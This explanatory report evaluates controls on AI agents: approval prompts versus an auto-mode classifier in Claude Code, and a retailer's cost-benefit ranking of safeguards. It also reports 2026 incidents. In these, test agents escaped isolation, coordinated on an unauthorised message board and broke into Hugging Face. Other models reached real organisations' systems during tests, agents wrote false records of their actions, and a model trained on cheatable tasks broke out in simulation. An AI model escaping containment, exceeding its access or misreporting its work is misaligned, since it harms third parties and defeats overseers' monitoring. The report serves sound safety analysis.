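### Human approval of an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

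A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% were dangerous. Other figures suggest more strongly that people have stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual requests, and 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands.

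To measure how much people caught, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Its published totals imply these counts:

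| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that it allowed, or 5%, well below their overall rate. Using both controls would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because they tended to miss the same commands.

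Results may well differ elsewhere. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, which make its product more useful. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

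Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, it announced plans to extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. Claude Code still returns to manual approval if auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

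Human approval already ranked last at the retailer. If employees caught only 13.6% of false refunds, approval would return about 20p for each pound spent, which is below the low end of the retailer's range. The ranking wouldn't change, but there would be a stronger case for having staff check only the largest refunds, because they would see fewer requests and might read each one. The retailer should still test its own employees with made-up claims, because refund requests differ from coding commands.

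### What developers changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their controls in 2026 after their own models did things that nobody had authorised. In the first case, OpenAI paused employees' access to its model for long tasks because of the model's failures. OpenAI had designed its earlier tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and many of its controls judged one action at a time. The model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result its user would not have approved.

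The second, more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment. Some of the agents escaped onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report attributes this to attempts to pass the test. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests.

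Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The test environment was supposed to be offline but had an open internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed.

| Case | Missing or weak | Added or moved up | Evidence of effect |
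|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model for long tasks | Tests of long tasks, oversight of whole sessions | A monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, tests based on the failures, training to remember instructions | Replay of a small set of cases, with no figures |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Isolation, monitoring of internal tests, response to early warnings | Separate layers of network isolation, compulsory monitoring, a rule for pausing, training to stop safely when a task is impossible | Retrospective tests and preliminary experiments |
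| Anthropic, outside tests | More than one layer of defence, live monitoring of most tests | Stronger isolation, a live classifier that can end a test, checks of the environment, explicit limits in the prompt | Retrospective tests of several monitors |

OpenAI replayed the long-task cases and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than the old ones, and that the ones they missed were all low in severity. This result is hard to assess because OpenAI didn't publish how many cases it replayed, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour.

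OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The first estimate can't show how OpenAI's monitors would do on a different case. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, and a monitor will probably do well on a case its developers have studied.

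Anthropic used a better design to test the classifier in auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, supplied a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

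An alarm also has to make someone act. The share of incidents it prevents is:

P(alarm in time) × P(someone stops the activity, given an alarm)

If a monitor flags 90% of incidents in time and staff stop half of those, monitoring prevents 45% of incidents. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the hacking tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop them. At Anthropic, human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated checks on training tasks as false alarms.

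OpenAI's new rule addresses the second probability. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when nobody is sure seems sensible for a test that can wait. OpenAI has not published data on how well staff follow the rule or how often it interrupts harmless work.

Anthropic's later assessment compares several monitors on the three incidents the company had studied in depth. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that screen one of its public models for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. This miss is a reason for caution about OpenAI's decision to invest heavily in monitoring reasoning, although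 the two companies' monitors differ.

Both companies also began to treat impossible tasks as a safety problem. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution. This check is cheap compared with rebuilding a network, though neither company has measured how many incidents it would prevent.

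Outside investigators examined what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes among the questions outside the agreed scope.

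The investigation gives organisations a reason to protect their logs, because about 7% of the transcripts the team examined contained false records of an agent's actions, all on a small scale. The retailer's log should therefore record refunds directly from the payment system instead of relying on the agent's account.

### Biases in learning from incidents

Nobody sees the harm that a control prevents. At the midpoint of their range, the permission limits would prevent 14 of the retailer's 20 disclosures a year. Staff would still have to deal with the other six, and a director reviewing the £80,000 cost might conclude from those that the limits had failed. The filter's activity is easier to see because it produces a daily count of the emails it has held, whether or not they would have done damage. To make the comparison fairer, the retailer could log every record request that the database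 refuses.

Organisations also put more resources into areas where incidents have recently occurred. In spring 2026, before it knew about its own incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. After July, Anthropic and OpenAI both made protecting evaluations a priority. That was reasonable because the protection had been weak, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the recent one.

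After an incident, the retailer can ask whether any of its estimates should change. With the limits and logging in place, it expects about five disclosures a year at full volume, so one disclosure this month is roughly what it predicted and gives it no reason to change the ranking. An attack by a route missing from the attack graph would be a reason to change it, even if the attack did no harm.

A control can get credit for a quiet period that would have happened anyway. Suppose the retailer has three disclosures in one quarter and buys a new control in response. If it averages five disclosures a year, it would have an 87% chance of fewer than three in the next quarter even if the control did nothing. Organisations tend to buy controls after unusually bad periods, so the average control will seem to work.

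Sometimes the control wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not operating on that traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself. Those conversations can't count as evidence that the classifiers work, because the classifiers never screened them.

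A lack of recorded incidents is also evidence only about the environments that were monitored. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring employees' access to the model for long tasks. On the same day, it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. This finding did not contradict the statement, because the agents had been running in a test environment without the same safeguards.

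### Near misses, shared incidents and comparison groups

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they usually happen more often than harm does, and organisations can learn from them with less damage. Help Net Security reports that three in four organisations in the Illumio survey had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had an AI system connect to another system without security approval.

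OpenAI had several near misses before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They removed some of the weaknesses and restarted the tests two days later. But the leaders handling that incident did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

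Warnings are easier to recognise after the harm has happened, and staff at a company running thousands of tests will see many oddities that turn out to be harmless. A near-miss report should therefore go to someone who can compare it with others and has the authority to stop the work. At the retailer, staff could report any case in which the agent requested a record it didn't need, even if the database denied access. A rise in these reports wouldn't prove that the agent had become worse, because staff may have become better at reporting.

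When one company discloses an incident, another can discover failures it has missed in its own records. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By then, the earliest of the incidents Anthropic initially reported had gone unnoticed for about three months.

A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The retailer could ask its supplier and other customers what has gone wrong with the same agent, how much email was involved and what controls were in place.

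Comparison groups show what would have happened without the control. Anthropic built one for the quality checks it uses to remove training tasks that reward cheating. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

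The experiment shows some of the harm the checks prevented, and supports Anthropic's view that they "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents". It can't show how many incidents they prevented, because it concentrated flawed tasks in one model's training, whereas a normal training run without the checks would probably have mixed them with many sound ones.

A test of prompt injection shows why results with a control should be compared with results without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about one in 1,100, so nearly all the resistance in that test came from the models rather than from auto mode.

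The retailer can already evaluate its filter well in log-only mode, where staff can compare the filter's decisions with what the attacks achieve. To test human approval, it could send a random half of the planted refund claims to employees and let the agent handle the rest in a test copy. It should not remove the permission limits on real customers' records to create a comparison group, because nobody can reverse a disclosure.

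### Revising the retailer's ranking

The retailer plants 20 attacks during log-only mode, and the filter catches 12. That is exactly the 60% it had required before moving on, so one more miss would have held the project back. But the retailer shouldn't simply write 60% into its table, since another 20 attacks could easily give a different result. It can calculate a range as follows:

1. Before the trial, treat every catch rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
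2. If the filter catches k of n attacks, the new estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 13/22, or 59%.
3. The probabilities of the possible catch rates now follow a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, which are 13 and 9. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 38% to 78%.
4. At the low end, the filter removes 38% of £500,000, or £190,000. Dividing by its £60,000 cost gives £3.20 for each pound.

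| Control | Low end, before | Low end, after | Midpoint or estimate, before | Midpoint or estimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Input filter | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Logging with rollback | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Human approval | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ranked by the low ends of the ranges, the filter moves from third place to second, behind the permission limits. It rises mainly because the trial made the worst results in its original range unlikely. The central estimate, which was 55% before the trial, hardly changed. The starting assumption makes little difference here. If the retailer had begun as though it had already seen one catch and one miss, the estimate would be 58%.

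The limits also remain the better choice by regret. Their largest regret falls from £200,000 to £140,000, and the filter's falls from £250,000 to £160,000. With the filter's original high end of 90%, raising its low end to 35% would have put it first. The trial raised the low end to 38% but also reduced the high end to 78%, so the filter still comes second.

A larger trial could reverse the order. If the filter had caught 120 of 200 attacks, the range would be about 53–67%, and even at the low end the filter would return £4.40 for each pound, compared with £3.40 for the limits. A few incidents can establish very little. Auto mode would have blocked two of Anthropic's three incidents, which by the same method gives an estimate of 60% and a range of about 19–93%.

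The retailer should also keep separate counts for the two kinds of attack, because the overall catch rate can hide a weakness against the one that causes the larger loss. Suppose ten of the planted attacks sought customer records and ten sought refunds, and the filter caught four of the first group and eight of the second. The estimated catch rates would be 42% for disclosures and 75% for false refunds. The filter would then remove about £242,000 a year instead of £295,000, and return £4.00 for each pound, the same as the limits at their midpoint.

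The retailer already has the limits and logging, so it only has to decide whether to add the filter. At full volume, those two controls leave an expected loss of £84,000 to £186,000 a year. If the filter works independently of them, it would reduce this to between £18,000 and £115,000, entirely below the directors' limit of £150,000. The official could then consider approving the agent for all 10,000 emails.

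If the filter catches only attacks that the other controls would have stopped, it adds no protection, and the loss could still reach £186,000. The retailer can't tell from the first 20 attacks whether this is the case, because it counted what the filter caught without checking what the limits would have blocked. The next set should contain only attacks that the limits allow, such as emails from impostors who pose as a customer and ask for that customer's record.
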